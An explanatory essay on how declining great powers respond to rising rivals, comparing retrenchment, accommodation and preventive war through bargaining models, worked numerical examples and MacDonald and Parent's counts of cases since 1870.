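# Retrenchment and Accommodation by Declining Great Powers as Alternatives to Preventive War

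## What a declining great power can do

A great power that is losing ground to a rival can reduce its need for strength through retrenchment or accommodation. Retrenchment is a deliberate reduction in the overall cost of a state's foreign policy. Accommodation means making concessions to the rising power on territory, influence, status or rules to avoid conflict with it. The best-known alternative is preventive war, which a state begins now because its leaders expect the balance of power to be worse later.

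A great power is, roughly, a state whose armed forces and economy let it affect events well outside its own region. A great power in decline rarely gets poorer. Suppose three great powers, A, B and C, have a yearly gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of an economy) of 50, 30 and 20, which are also their percentage shares of the total. Ten years later A produces 55, B 60 and C 25. All three economies have grown, but A's share of the new total of 140 has fallen to 39 percent, while B's has risen to 43 percent. A is in relative decline, meaning that its share of power has fallen compared with other states. B has also overtaken A, which makes this an ordinal transition, the point at which one great power drops below another in the ranking. C's share also fell, from 20 to 18 percent, but it still ranks third.

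The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent have done most of the counting in this field. Their policy brief for International Security, *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011), uses the term "acute relative decline" only when a great power loses a place in the ranking by share of world output and the loss lasts five years or more. This rule is clear and easy to check, but it leaves out how leaders judge decline in a crisis, when they do not rely on GDP figures. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) ties decline to leaders' perceptions of their military power and potential relative to a particular adversary. In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), a review of MacDonald and Parent's later book, the historian Philip Zelikow points out that German fears of decline before 1914 are missing from their data because they do not fit the GDP measure. Yet in July 1914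 the German chancellor was talking about Russia's fast-growing army. A count based on GDP can therefore miss some cases in which fear of decline contributed to a war.

### The options, from reform to war

The political scientist Robert Gilpin gives the classic list of options in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A dominant state pays to maintain an international order that suits it. As rivals grow, maintaining that order costs more relative to what the state can afford, so it has to find more resources or cut its costs. It can raise more through taxes, tribute or inflation, all of which provoke resistance, or it can use existing resources better, which Gilpin considers the most satisfactory answer but one that ageing societies seldom manage. It can cut costs by destroying the challenger, expanding to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, or reducing its commitments. Gilpin lists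 three ways to reduce commitments: abandoning them outright, allying with less threatening powers, and making concessions to the rising power.

That list has few intermediate options. In *Strategies of Prevention*, Walker (2008) objects to framing the choice as war or no war. He describes a range that runs from doing nothing or acquiescing, through containment and sustained coercive diplomacy, to preventive war. Combining Gilpin's options with Walker's gives roughly the following list, ordered approximately by how much money and how many lives each option takes at the outset.

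| Option | What the state does | An example | Whose example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reform at home | Raises its own output or efficiency | Revolutionary France conscripts the mass of its citizens | Gilpin |
| Cut spending | Pays for smaller forces | The United States as the Cold War ends | Zelikow |
| Withdraw | Gives up a post or a promise | The Byzantine Empire leaves its western provinces | Gilpin |
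| Shift burdens | Passes defence tasks or costs to allies or friendly local powers | The Nixon doctrine | Gilpin |
| Ally | Shares the costs and benefits of the existing order with a less threatening power | Britain and Japan, 1902 | Gilpin |
| Concede | Gives the rising power something it wants | Britain accepts American wishes on Venezuela's border, 1890s | Gilpin |
| Hold the line | Keeps its commitments and does not attack | The United States while the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons | Levy, in *Preventive War* |
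| Coerce | Uses threats, sanctions or other pressure | American measures against Japan before Pearl Harbor, possibly | Levy |
| Fight | Attacks while it still has the advantage | Sparta against Athens, 431 BC | Gilpin |

States combine these options freely, and the order reflects only their initial financial cost. A concession costs the treasury almost nothing but can bring down a government. Gilpin's option of expanding to a frontier that is cheaper to defend does not fit this order. Later Roman expansion aimed to save money on defence, but a state that expands to economise can easily end up with more to defend.

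Gilpin doubted that a state could get far with the peaceful options in this table, mostly because of how others would react. Retrenchment is a sign of weakness, so allies who see their protector fading seek the best terms they can get from the rising power, while rivals close in. Alliances are also risky because the great power tends to overpay, a small ally can drag it into quarrels that are not its own, and an ally that gains strength from the arrangement may turn on its patron, as the Goths did after Rome trained them. Gilpin therefore calls retrenchment "a hazardous course" and says that declining powers seldom pursue it.

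Gilpin also thinks that delaying retrenchment is worse, because a state that refuses to retrench and then has to do so after a threat or a defeat loses still more prestige. His chapter includes several states that retrenched. Venice alternated advance and retreat for centuries, and Byzantium and the United States after Vietnam also cut back. His main case is Britain before the First World War, which he calls an excellent example of a power that brought its commitments back in line with its means. These examples seem a little at odds with his remark that retrenchment is "seldom pursued", but he was not counting cases, and a handful of successes over two thousand years is compatible with his being right.

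### Retrenchment, accommodation and "appeasement"

Gilpin treats concessions to the rising power as the most difficult method of retrenchment. *Grand Strategies of Declining Powers* (MacDonald and Parent 2021) lists appeasement separately from retrenchment, alongside expansion, bluffing and binding. Separating the two is better because a state can do either without the other.

Under the Nixon doctrine, the United States tried to retrench by shifting part of the defence burden onto other states, without conceding anything to the Soviet Union. A declining power can also accommodate a rival without retrenching. For example, it can agree to a larger vote for the rival at the International Monetary Fund, which reduces its own influence but saves it no money. British policy towards Germany in the 1930s is a more serious case of accommodation. Levy thinks the critical factor behind it was an expectation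 that the shift in Germany's favour would be temporary. A government that believes this has a reason to concede now but no particular reason to shrink its forces. Around 1900, Britain combined retrenchment and accommodation, settling with one rival after another so that it could concentrate on Germany, to which it did not give way.

Retrenchment is hard to define, and the wider the definition, the easier it is to find examples. In Zelikow's summary, MacDonald and Parent include reviving the economy and making new friends as well as cutting budgets and commitments, and they insist that none of this has to amount to retreat. Gilpin would have classed economic revival as finding more resources, not as retrenchment. Zelikow agrees with MacDonald and Parent's general argument but finds the labels difficult to apply here. He gives the example of the George H. W. Bush administration, which within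 about four years started large cuts in defence spending, fought a war in the Gulf and worked to keep America's military tie to Europe. Few people call its European policy retrenchment.

"Appeasement" was once an ordinary word for concessions of this kind. The historian E. H. Carr defended the policy in *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, written just before the Second World War. He argued that the states that gain most from the existing order have a moral obligation to make the larger concessions, but will do so only if the challenger can put real pressure on them. The Munich agreement of September 1938, in which British prime minister Neville Chamberlain accepted Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, discredited the word. Six months later Hitler broke up the rest of the country, and within a year of the agreement Britain was at war over Poland. Since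 then, Gilpin complains, people have regarded appeasement as wrong in all circumstances, although Britain had appeased the United States before 1914 with great success.

Parham (2023), in *To Escape the Thucydides Trap, Washington Must Prioritize*, tries to explain why accommodation had such different results. In the 1890s the rising powers wanted things that mattered to Britain but were not vital to it, whereas in 1939 Germany threatened a vital interest, the balance of power in Europe. This explanation is plausible, but the distinction is easier to draw in hindsight, since Parham has to count Poland as a vital interest but not Czechoslovakia. He attributes the difference to the German-Soviet pact of August 1939, which Chamberlain could not have known about at Munich in 1938.

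### Preventive war and preemptive attack

Preventive war differs from preemption, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A state preempts when it believes the enemy is about to strike. It wages preventive war against a danger that is developing more slowly, and the adversary may have no plans to attack anyone. Levy illustrates the difference with two Israeli strikes. Israel preempted in 1967, when it hit Egypt's airfields because it expected an imminent war. Its 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was prevention on a small scale, aimed at a weapon that did not yet exist. Leaders who preempt would often prefer no war at all but feel they have run out of time, whereas leaders who act preventively want to fight now and would demand enormous concessions to give up the war. A state can wage preventive war without firing first. In 1914 German leaders insisted on waiting for Russia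 to mobilise so that Russia would be blamed.

Levy argues that scholars should study the preventive motive as one contributing cause of wars rather than treat "preventive war" as a type of war. In his account, the motive's strength depends on how fast leaders expect their military position to worsen, how far behind they expect to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and how likely they think they are to win now with acceptable losses. Leaders' attitudes to risk, the military's influence and domestic insecurity also strengthen or weaken it.

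A hypothetical example shows how these factors interact. Suppose a state's leaders value its present position at 100, and any war would subtract 30, win or lose. If they have a 70 percent chance of winning today, fighting now is worth 70 minus 30, or 40. In ten years their chance of winning will be 40 percent, so a war then is worth only 10. If no war comes, they keep the full 100. On these figures, attacking now is better than waiting only if they put the chance of a later war above two in three. If they also expect a stronger rival to demand concessions worth 20 in peacetime, the threshold drops to 57 percent. The result depends heavily on how pessimistic leaders are about the future. Those who are certain of a later war would always choose to fight now, while their chance of winning is higher. The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that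 sooner was better.

Even so, the preventive motive alone does not seem to start wars. In his later article, Levy writes that he can think of no historical case in which it was sufficient. He had also pointed out in 1987 that the motive is hard to verify, because a government that simply wants to conquer its neighbour has every reason to say that it was acting before the neighbour grew too strong. Only the leaders' private deliberations can show which motive was real, and sometimes even they do not.

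### Why writers expected war

The expectation that declining powers will go to war dates back at least to Thucydides, who wrote that the growth of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made their war inevitable. The political scientist Graham Allison has recently popularised the idea as the "Thucydides Trap". Gilpin generalised that statesmen faced with a choice between decline and fighting "have most generally fought". He called preventive war the first and most attractive response to decline, but warned that those who start one soon lose control of it.

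Declining powers can have decent reasons to prefer preventive war to the alternatives. War might remove the source of the problem, whereas reform is slow and alliances, as Levy puts it, treat the symptoms. He suspects that great powers are reluctant to rely on others for their long-term security. He also cites experiments in which people facing a near-certain loss tend to gamble on avoiding it, and a government in decline faces such a loss. Concessions have a further weakness because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep today's deal once it is stronger. Bargaining theorists call this the commitment problem.

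None of this shows how often declining powers fight. Gilpin acknowledged that his propositions were generalisations from history that nobody had yet tested against it. Anyone who looks for the causes of the great wars will find worried declining powers in many of them, but will miss the declining powers that cut their commitments and avoided war.

MacDonald and Parent made the opposing case in the article *Graceful Decline?* (2011) and its accompanying policy brief, arguing that retrenchment is the usual response to decline and generally serves states better than refusing to retrench. Their reasoning is as hard-headed as Gilpin's. International politics is competitive, so a state that carries too many burdens and pretends to more strength than it has will lose out to more disciplined rivals, which gives leaders a strong incentive to cut back. Walker's three long case studies, of Britain,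 Russia and the United States from 1816 onwards, are consistent with this, as leaders mostly preferred non-military measures.

Researchers can count how often declining powers retrench once they agree on what counts as retrenchment, but it is harder to establish whether retrenchment helps. Parham, drawing on the same research, notes that it generally succeeds only when the decline is small, and a small decline might have reversed itself anyway. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) describes the relative decline of the United States as apparently inevitable but a major war with China as unlikely, largely because both have nuclear weapons. If that is right, a peaceful transition this century would be weak evidence that Gilpin was wrong about earlier ones.

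## When bargaining theory predicts war and when it predicts concession

Levy argues that the preventive motive depends partly on how likely leaders think a later war is. But bargaining theory treats war as a negotiation that has broken down, and in some of its models a declining state has good reason to attack even when everyone knows that its rival will never attack it. In others, the declining state does better to make concessions. The difference depends mostly on how fast power is shifting and what the declining state knows about its rival.

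Bargaining theory starts from the fact that war is wasteful. When two states fight over a province, one ends up with it, but people have died and towns have burned. If they had split the province according to each side's chance of winning, both would have come out ahead by avoiding that destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why sensible leaders ever miss such a deal. One reason is that each side may exaggerate its strength or resolve to get better terms, so they misjudge each other. The other is the commitment problem.

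### The promise a rising state cannot make

In every period of Fearon's model, the rising state demands a share of whatever the two states dispute, and the declining state either accepts or fights a war that settles the dispute for good. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is still fairly weak, and would gladly promise not to raise its demands later. But once it is stronger, the declining state's only alternative to a bad deal will be a war it will probably lose, so the rising state will be able to demand more and get it. Both governments foresee this, and no outside authority can enforce the promise. The declining state therefore has to compare war now with peace on whatever terms its rival will later be able to impose.

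The declining state fears those future terms even if it expects no invasion. Fearon illustrates this with the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, though it would not have invaded the United States next.

In this model, war can break out without error or malice between states that agree about who is stronger, know each other's aims and would rather avoid the costs of fighting. Fearon suggests that Russian leaders in 1914 might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to give Austria-Hungary and Germany less reason to attack, but the promise was not worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it. He does not think this problem alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

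The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept bigger demands, its rival would gain no leverage by growing stronger, and the declining state would have no reason to attack this year. But next year it will prefer accepting those demands to fighting from a weaker position, and its rival knows this.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 every year, and each values next year's pie at 0.9 of this year's (the discount factor). The stream of pies is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pie every year, starting with this one. War also reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year forever, through debt and damage. If the declining state has a chance p of winning, fighting is worth W = (p − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) to it, or 6 when p is 0.7.

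Now suppose p will drop to 0.4 next year and stay there. War next year would be worth only 3, so the rising state, which sets the terms, will offer exactly 3, which is worth 2.7 today. To match the value of fighting now, the declining state must receive 6 − 2.7 = 3.3 pies this year, but there is only one. Even if the rising state hands over the whole pie, peace is worth 3.7 and war is worth 6, so the declining state attacks.

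Fighting leaves both states worse off than a permanent 70–30 split would. The declining state gets 6 instead of 7, and the rising state gets 2 instead of 3. But by next year the rising state could get 7 by pressing its advantage, so it would have a reason to abandon a split that gives it only 3.

If the same fall takes ten years, at 0.03 a year, the rising state can offer enough to prevent war. War next year would be worth 5.7 to the declining state, or 5.13 discounted to today, so it needs only 0.87 of this year's pie to stay at peace. The share it needs drops to 0.84 the next year and 0.60 in the tenth, then settles at 0.30 once its decline stops. Throughout the decline, it gets more than its chance of winning would seem to justify, because its rival is giving it extra to keep the peace while the balance shifts. The rising state concedes by waiting for its gains, and the declining state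 concedes by accepting a smaller share each year.

In general, the declining state needs p − 0.1, plus nine times the coming year's fall in p. The table applies this rule to a fall in p from 0.7 to 0.4 at different speeds.

| Years the fall takes | Fall each year | Share of this year's pie needed for peace | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.30 | War |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.95 | War |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1.05 | War |
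| 7 | 0.043 | 0.99 | Peace |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.87 | Peace |

At p = 0.7, a one-year fall of more than about 0.044 leads to war. The total decline matters much less. The state could fall from 0.7 to 0.1 at 0.03 a year without a war, but a single drop of 0.05 would cause one even if no further decline followed.

The limit also depends on the odds of winning, the cost of war and the states' patience. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning now can tolerate a yearly fall of only 0.022, because it has more to gain from fighting at once. Costlier wars raise the limit. At p = 0.7, doubling the cost of war to 0.2 a year raises it to 0.056. If war costs the declining state 0.7 a year or more, attacking is worth nothing to it however fast it declines, which is roughly how nuclear weapons enter the argument. Patience lowers the limit. If the states value next year's pie at 0.95 of this year's, the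 limit falls to 0.021, because the worse terms to come weigh more heavily.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalises the result, building partly on a model from his 1999 book. War follows if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting increases from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace saves. This condition does not depend on who makes the offers. In the example, peace saves 2 of the 10 pies, and Powell's condition guarantees war only if p drops by more than about 0.24 in a year. The limit of 0.044 is much lower because it assumes that the rising state will dictate all later terms. Between the two figures, the outcome depends on who has more bargaining power in later negotiations. A fall of 0.30 leads to war either way.

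Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attack. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

Economic growth alone seems unlikely to change a great power's chance of winning, p, by thirty percentage points in a year, although a rival's first nuclear weapons might. If growth does shift p more slowly than that, the model implies that most economic declines should pass without a preventive war. This can be tested against the historical record, though with some difficulty because nobody observes p.

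### What happens when the assumptions fail

The worked example assumes that both sides know how strong they are and will be. In practice each may think that it is the one in decline, which gives both a reason to fight early. Levy gives the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as a possible case, in which France feared Prussia's rise and Prussia worried about French army reforms. Fearon adds that a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is stronger than others believe. That motive comes from hidden information and would exist even if the state were not losing strength.

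The example also contains only two states. A declining power with several rivals has to consider how a preventive war against one of them would affect its position against the others, and a victory that leaves it exhausted may be no use. In *The Preemptive Paradox*, Jeffrey Treistman (2017) argues that established great powers rarely try to stop new ones from emerging because they worry more about the rivals they already have. Britain and France largely left Prussia alone in the mid-eighteenth century while they balanced against each other. His argument concerns newcomers that are still fairly weak, so it applies less well to a challenger that has nearly caught up.

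The states in the example cannot bargain over power itself, but real states sometimes do. A rising state that expects an attack has a reason to give away some of its new strength or to limit it. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, so that they had less reason to attack it. In the example, the rising state would only have to slow its rise from 0.30 a year to 0.044 to avoid an attack. A state can give up fortresses and provinces, and perhaps warships, but it is hard to see how it would hand over its population growth or its factories' productivity.

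Governments are not single decision-makers either, and Powell shows how a war that is bad for the state can benefit the people running it. To illustrate his model, suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of a disputed territory's value. The state as a whole should settle for anything above 54 percent of the territory, and its opponent would concede up to 64 percent. But suppose whoever holds office keeps 80 percent of what the state gets and the opposition receives the rest. The government has a 40 percent chance of surviving if it settles and an 80 percent chance if it fights and wins. It will then refuse any settlement below about 83 percent, which is more than its opponent would concede. In this case the speed of the state's decline abroad makes no difference, because domestic politics is what prevents a settlement.

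Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that one war would be cheaper than paying indefinitely. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state could also end the expense by giving up the commitment, if it can bear to lose what it is defending.

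In Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising state has every reason to wait because it will be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that some weak but rising states went to war, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. This weakens the models as general accounts of how wars start. It bears less on what a declining state should do, although a declining state that makes concessions is relying on its rival to wait.

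### Conceding to find out what the rising state wants

In Fearon's model, the rising state always takes everything its strength allows. Real rising states may want only a border adjustment or a canal. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) presents an earlier model, based on Britain's position in the 1930s, in which the declining state does not know whether its rival's aims are limited. If they are, the declining state prefers to satisfy them. If they are unlimited, it prefers to fight soon, because its chances are getting worse. Making a concession gives the declining state information about its rival but leaves it in a weaker position if war comes.

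A simplified version of this choice can use the numbers from the worked example. The declining state can fight now, which is worth 6, or concede a fifth of the pie. If its rival wanted only that, the declining state keeps 0.8 a year for ever, worth 8. If its rival then demands everything, the declining state fights next year. When p falls by 0.03 a year, conceding first and fighting later is worth 5.93, only 0.07 less than fighting now, so the declining state should concede if it sees even a 4 percent chance that its rival's aims are limited. If p is about to drop by 0.30, however, conceding and then fighting is worth only 3.5, and the chance of limited aims has to exceed about 56 percent.

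Speed still matters, but a rapid decline no longer guarantees war. A declining state that is fairly confident that its rival's aims are limited will concede even when facing a fall of 0.30. Much of the disagreement about accommodation is therefore about whether a rising state will stop once it has what it asked for or demand more as it grows stronger.

In his 2006 article, Powell describes British and French policy towards Hitler as a series of growing concessions of this kind, and points out that war came as the uncertainty shrank. A few days before the war began, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

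An ambitious rising state has good reason to look modest until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so its acceptance of a concession may reveal very little about its intentions. Brandon Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, suggests that the declining state can learn more by withdrawing from a region and watching what its rival does there. While the declining state's forces are present, hostile and friendly rivals both behave well, so good behaviour is weak evidence of friendliness. After the withdrawal, a hostile rival has more to gain from moving in at once, so staying away is stronger evidence.

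Suppose half of all rising states are hostile. If the forces in place keep nine in ten of the hostile ones quiet, a quiet rising state has a 53 percent chance of being friendly, barely above the initial 50 percent. If only four in ten of the hostile ones stay quiet after the withdrawal, that chance rises to 71 percent. The declining state may lose the region, so the test only makes sense in a place that its rival wants and that it can do without. The declining state also has to learn the rival's intentions while it is still strong enough to act on them.

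*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about limited containment, meaning opposition that stops short of war. Containment and withdrawal both affect whether a hostile state pretends to be friendly, but they change different parts of its calculation. Such a state pretends so that others will leave it alone. If it meets some opposition however it behaves, it gains less by pretending and is more likely to reveal its hostility. A declining state could try both policies, withdrawing in one region while holding firm in another.

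These models are better as advice than as an explanation of what states have done. In his 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder examined four cases of great power decline, including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere. The cases largely fitted his hypotheses, but he found that leaders were mostly unaware that retrenchment or limited opposition could give them information, and that those who retrenched did so for other reasons.

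### Whether concessions invite more demands

Machiavelli made the standard objection to concession in *The Discourses*. A ruler who gives in to a threat to avoid war usually fails to avoid it, because the other side respects him less and demands more, while his own supporters lose enthusiasm. *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations* (DiMuccio 1998) makes much the same complaint as Gilpin about the legacy of Munich, and adds that most journalists and politicians have ignored the research on appeasement. But Machiavelli's objection is serious. It combines the claim that the same rival will demand more with the claim that other states will conclude that the ruler is weak, and the two need separate answers.

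The same rival may well come back, especially if the concession made it stronger. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models a dispute over territory in which holding more land improves a state's chance of winning a war. As long as small pieces of land bring only small changes in strength, the weaker side never fights at the outset, even though the land it gives up will be used against it. The stronger side always asks for just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between fighting and giving way.

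Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. With the discount factor and war costs used above, the stronger side then takes 1% of the whole territory each year. Starting from an even split, it holds 90% after forty years. At that point war is worth nothing to the other side, which gives up the rest. Each concession has led to another, as Machiavelli warned, but in this model the losing state has no better option than appeasement, because fighting would at no point have left it better off.

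The result no longer holds when one piece of land, such as a mountain pass or a line of fortifications, changes the balance abruptly. In Fearon's version, any jump in strength can cause a war between sufficiently patient states. Powell thinks this is an artefact of how Fearon counts the cost of fighting. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the value at stake, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war. A concession would have to raise the rival's chance of winning by about 11 percentage points at once if war destroys a tenth of the value, and by 25 points if it destroys a fifth. Powell gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 as an example of a concession that was itself a source of military power.

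Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands were worth little, but the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and their refusal led to the Winter War. A declining state should examine how a concession would change the military balance before it considers how much territory is involved.

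The claim about other states watching also has a respectable theory behind it, which economists developed for a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. A price war in the first town loses money, but it may scare off the other competitors if they do not know whether the store prefers fighting to giving in. Giving in would show that it does not. Fearon applies the same reasoning to states: a leader may choose war despite the losses if a deal would lead others to conclude that he has much to lose by using force. Some writers explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

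In *Rational Appeasement*, Daniel Treisman (2004) argues that this reasoning leaves out the state's limited resources. In his model, one state faces two challengers in turn. The challengers do not know whether the state is strong and can win the stakes by fighting, or weak and would gain nothing. Fighting the first challenger improves the state's reputation but uses up forces it would need against the second.

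Suppose the stakes in each dispute are worth 3, each side loses 1 by fighting, and both challengers think there is an 80 percent chance that the state is strong. If fighting did not weaken the state, fighting the first challenger could deter the second. Now suppose that a first fight halves what even a strong state can win in a second one. The second challenger can give up 3 without a fight, or it can challenge, with an 80 percent chance of losing 2.5 (half the stakes plus the 1 lost by fighting). It loses only 2 on average by challenging, so it challenges. If the state had conceded to the first challenger and kept its strength, the second would have an 80 percent chance of losing 4 by challenging, an average loss of 3.2, so it would not challenge. Even a strong state does better by conceding to the first challenger, because it then gets 3 from the second without fighting, whereas it gets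 2.5 by fighting both.

Conceding also need not damage a state's reputation, because observers cannot infer weakness from a concession that a strong state would have made in the same circumstances. Treisman argues that American concessions to a nuclear-armed adversary would not indicate that Washington was unwilling to fight a non-nuclear one. He also reports that researchers have found only sketchy evidence that states are seen as irresolute when they decline to fight.

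Treisman's historical example of the opposite policy is Spain after 1618, whose ministers put the monarchy's reputation ahead of its finances and intervened in one crisis after another. While Spain fought over the succession in Mantua, in northern Italy, funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch were not intimidated, and they captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. He offers this as an illustration rather than a test, which is fair, since Spain also suffered plague and economic depression.

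Moritz Graefrath (2024), in *The false peril of great power retrenchment*, disputes the common view that rivals regularly move into whatever a retrenching power leaves behind and greatly harm that power by doing so. The paper also distinguishes between types of withdrawal. In Treisman's terms, a power can save resources and lose little by leaving a post that rivals do not want or cannot easily use.

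Treisman's argument does not apply when a declining power faces a challenger that could destroy it in a single round, or a war that would leave the winner stronger than before. Over part of the range he studies, both policies are possible, and which one works depends on what observers already believe, which the theory does not determine. The argument also requires at least the prospect of a second challenger. Machiavelli similarly warned against concessions only when a ruler had one enemy; he thought a ruler with several would be wiser to give some of his possessions to one of them.

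## How often declining powers retrenched since 1870

The closest thing to a test of the bargaining models is a count of how declining powers responded. MacDonald and Parent have made such a count twice, in *Graceful Decline?* and in their 2018 book *Twilight of the Titans*. Both times they found that most declining powers retrenched and that aggression was uncommon. But they had fewer than twenty cases, and critics dispute what they counted as decline and as retrenchment.

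### The eighteen cases of 2011

MacDonald and Parent begin in 1870, when reliable GDP data start, according to Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018). They found eighteen cases of acute relative decline, meaning a lasting loss of rank by GDP. They then compared these states' behavior over five years with that of other great powers over periods of the same length. The table gives the results from their policy brief in International Security.

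| Measure | Declining powers | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 (61–83%) | None given |
| War close to the loss of rank | 1 to 4 of 18 (6–22%) | None given |
| Regained their rank | 6 of 15 that retrenched | None of those that did not |
| Military personnel, five-year change | −0.8% | +2.1% for powers not in decline |
| Military spending, five-year change | +2.2% | +8.4% for powers not in decline |
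| New alliance agreements in five years | 3.6 after large declines | 1.75 for the average great power |
| Chance of starting a dispute | 26% lower | The average great power |
| Chance of being in a dispute | 25% lower | The average great power |

A "dispute" here is a quarrel in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses military force. The figures for retrenchment and war are ranges because some cases are ambiguous. Four of the eighteen powers retrenched on a generous reading of the evidence but not on a strict one.

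Declining powers raised military spending by about 0.4 percent a year on average, while other great powers raised theirs by about 1.6 percent. This gap may not reflect a decision to retrench, because a state whose economy is growing slowly will show the same pattern if it keeps spending the same share of GDP on defence. The personnel figures are better evidence of a choice, since an army does not shrink automatically when growth slows, but the difference between the two groups is small. An army of 500,000 would lose 4,000 soldiers over five years at the declining powers' average rate and gain 10,500 at the other powers' rate.

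MacDonald and Parent treat the speed of decline as the most important factor. The faster a state declined, the more it retrenched, turned to allies, and avoided disputes. Democracies and autocracies retrenched about equally often, which MacDonald and Parent take as evidence that pressure from abroad matters more than the type of government.

This seems to contradict the bargaining models, in which a fast decline makes a state attack. Both can be right if none of the eighteen declines was fast enough to make war attractive. In that case, a state declining at four times the usual speed would still prefer to adjust, but would have to adjust more.

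### The sixteen cases of 2018

The book has sixteen cases instead of eighteen. *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* (马, 2020), a Chinese review, lists the nine states that the book treats as great powers: Britain, Germany, Italy, France, Russia (later the Soviet Union), Japan, Austria-Hungary, the United States and China. MacDonald and Parent adapted the list from a standard register of states and ranked the nine using historical GDP estimates by the British economist Angus Maddison.

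They also measured the depth of each decline by how much the state's share of the great powers' combined GDP fell in the five years after it lost its place. A fall of less than 2 percentage points is shallow, 2 to 4 is moderate, and more than 4 is deep. They expected states in shallow decline to economise mainly at home and states in deep decline to cut back abroad as well.

These changes are slow by the standards of the bargaining models. A deep decline starts at a loss of 4 points of GDP share in five years, or 0.8 points a year. In the earlier worked example, a state with a 70 percent chance of winning attacked only when that chance was about to drop by more than 4.4 points in a year. GDP share differs from the chance of winning, but for a state losing 0.8 points of share a year to attack, its chance of winning would have to fall more than five times as fast as its share.

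MacDonald and Parent examined six of the sixteen cases in detail. The table follows 马's account of them.

| Case | Depth | What the state did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1872 | Shallow | Retrenched and partly recovered |
| Russia, 1888 | Moderate | Retrenched, with more success abroad than at home |
| France, 1893 | Moderate | Retrenched, with more success at home than abroad |
| Russia, 1903 | Deep | Retrenched less than expected and refused deep reform |
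| Britain, 1908 | Shallow | Retrenched further than in 1872 |
| France, 1925 | Deep | Retrenched less than expected and lacked strong enough allies |

The theory fits worst in the two cases of deep decline, where the pressure to retrench should have been greatest. The study treats both as partial counter-evidence and notes that they ended in serious failure. States in deep decline may have the greatest need to retrench, but they have very little margin for error and so may be the least able to do it well.

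The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019) quotes the book's overall result. Of the sixteen declining powers, thirteen (81 percent) retrenched, two kept their existing policies, and one expanded.

Thirteen is probably the upper end of the count. *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (MacDonald and Parent 2024) divides the same cases by how many of four favourable conditions each state enjoyed. States with two or fewer conditions retrenched in 44 to 67 percent of cases, and states with three or four always did. If the range reflects ambiguous cases, as it did in 2011, only a group of nine can produce both percentages (four of nine and six of nine). The other seven states all retrenched, so the total is eleven to thirteen of sixteen, or 69 to 81 percent.

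Zelikow's review notes that the book omits two of the article's cases but does not explain why. The list depends on which states count as great powers and when, and on estimates of nineteenth-century GDP that economists still revise, so a small change to either could add or remove a case. Omitting these two cases hardly affects the share of declining powers that retrenched, which was 61 to 83 percent in the article.

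According to Defense One's summary of the book's evidence, rising states were not generally tempted to attack declining ones, although Gilpin had warned that rivals would close in on a state that retrenched. Defense One also reports that declining powers tended to win the conflicts they started. They probably won more because of caution than strength, since a state that avoids most fights can pick the ones it expects to win.

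Britain after 1946 and the Soviet Union after 1987 were both unusually belligerent by the book's measures, as 马 points out, although neither launched a preventive war. They may still have retrenched, because a government can cut its forces and commitments while getting into more quarrels over what remains.

### How much so few cases can show

If each declining power faces the same underlying chance of war and the cases are independent, an exact 95 percent confidence interval shows which values of that chance are reasonably compatible with the count.

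| Count | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 war in 18 cases | 6% | 0.1–27% |
| 4 wars in 18 cases | 22% | 6–48% |
| 11 retrenchments in 18 cases | 61% | 36–83% |
| 15 retrenchments in 18 cases | 83% | 59–96% |
| 11 retrenchments in 16 cases | 69% | 41–89% |
| 13 retrenchments in 16 cases | 81% | 54–96% |

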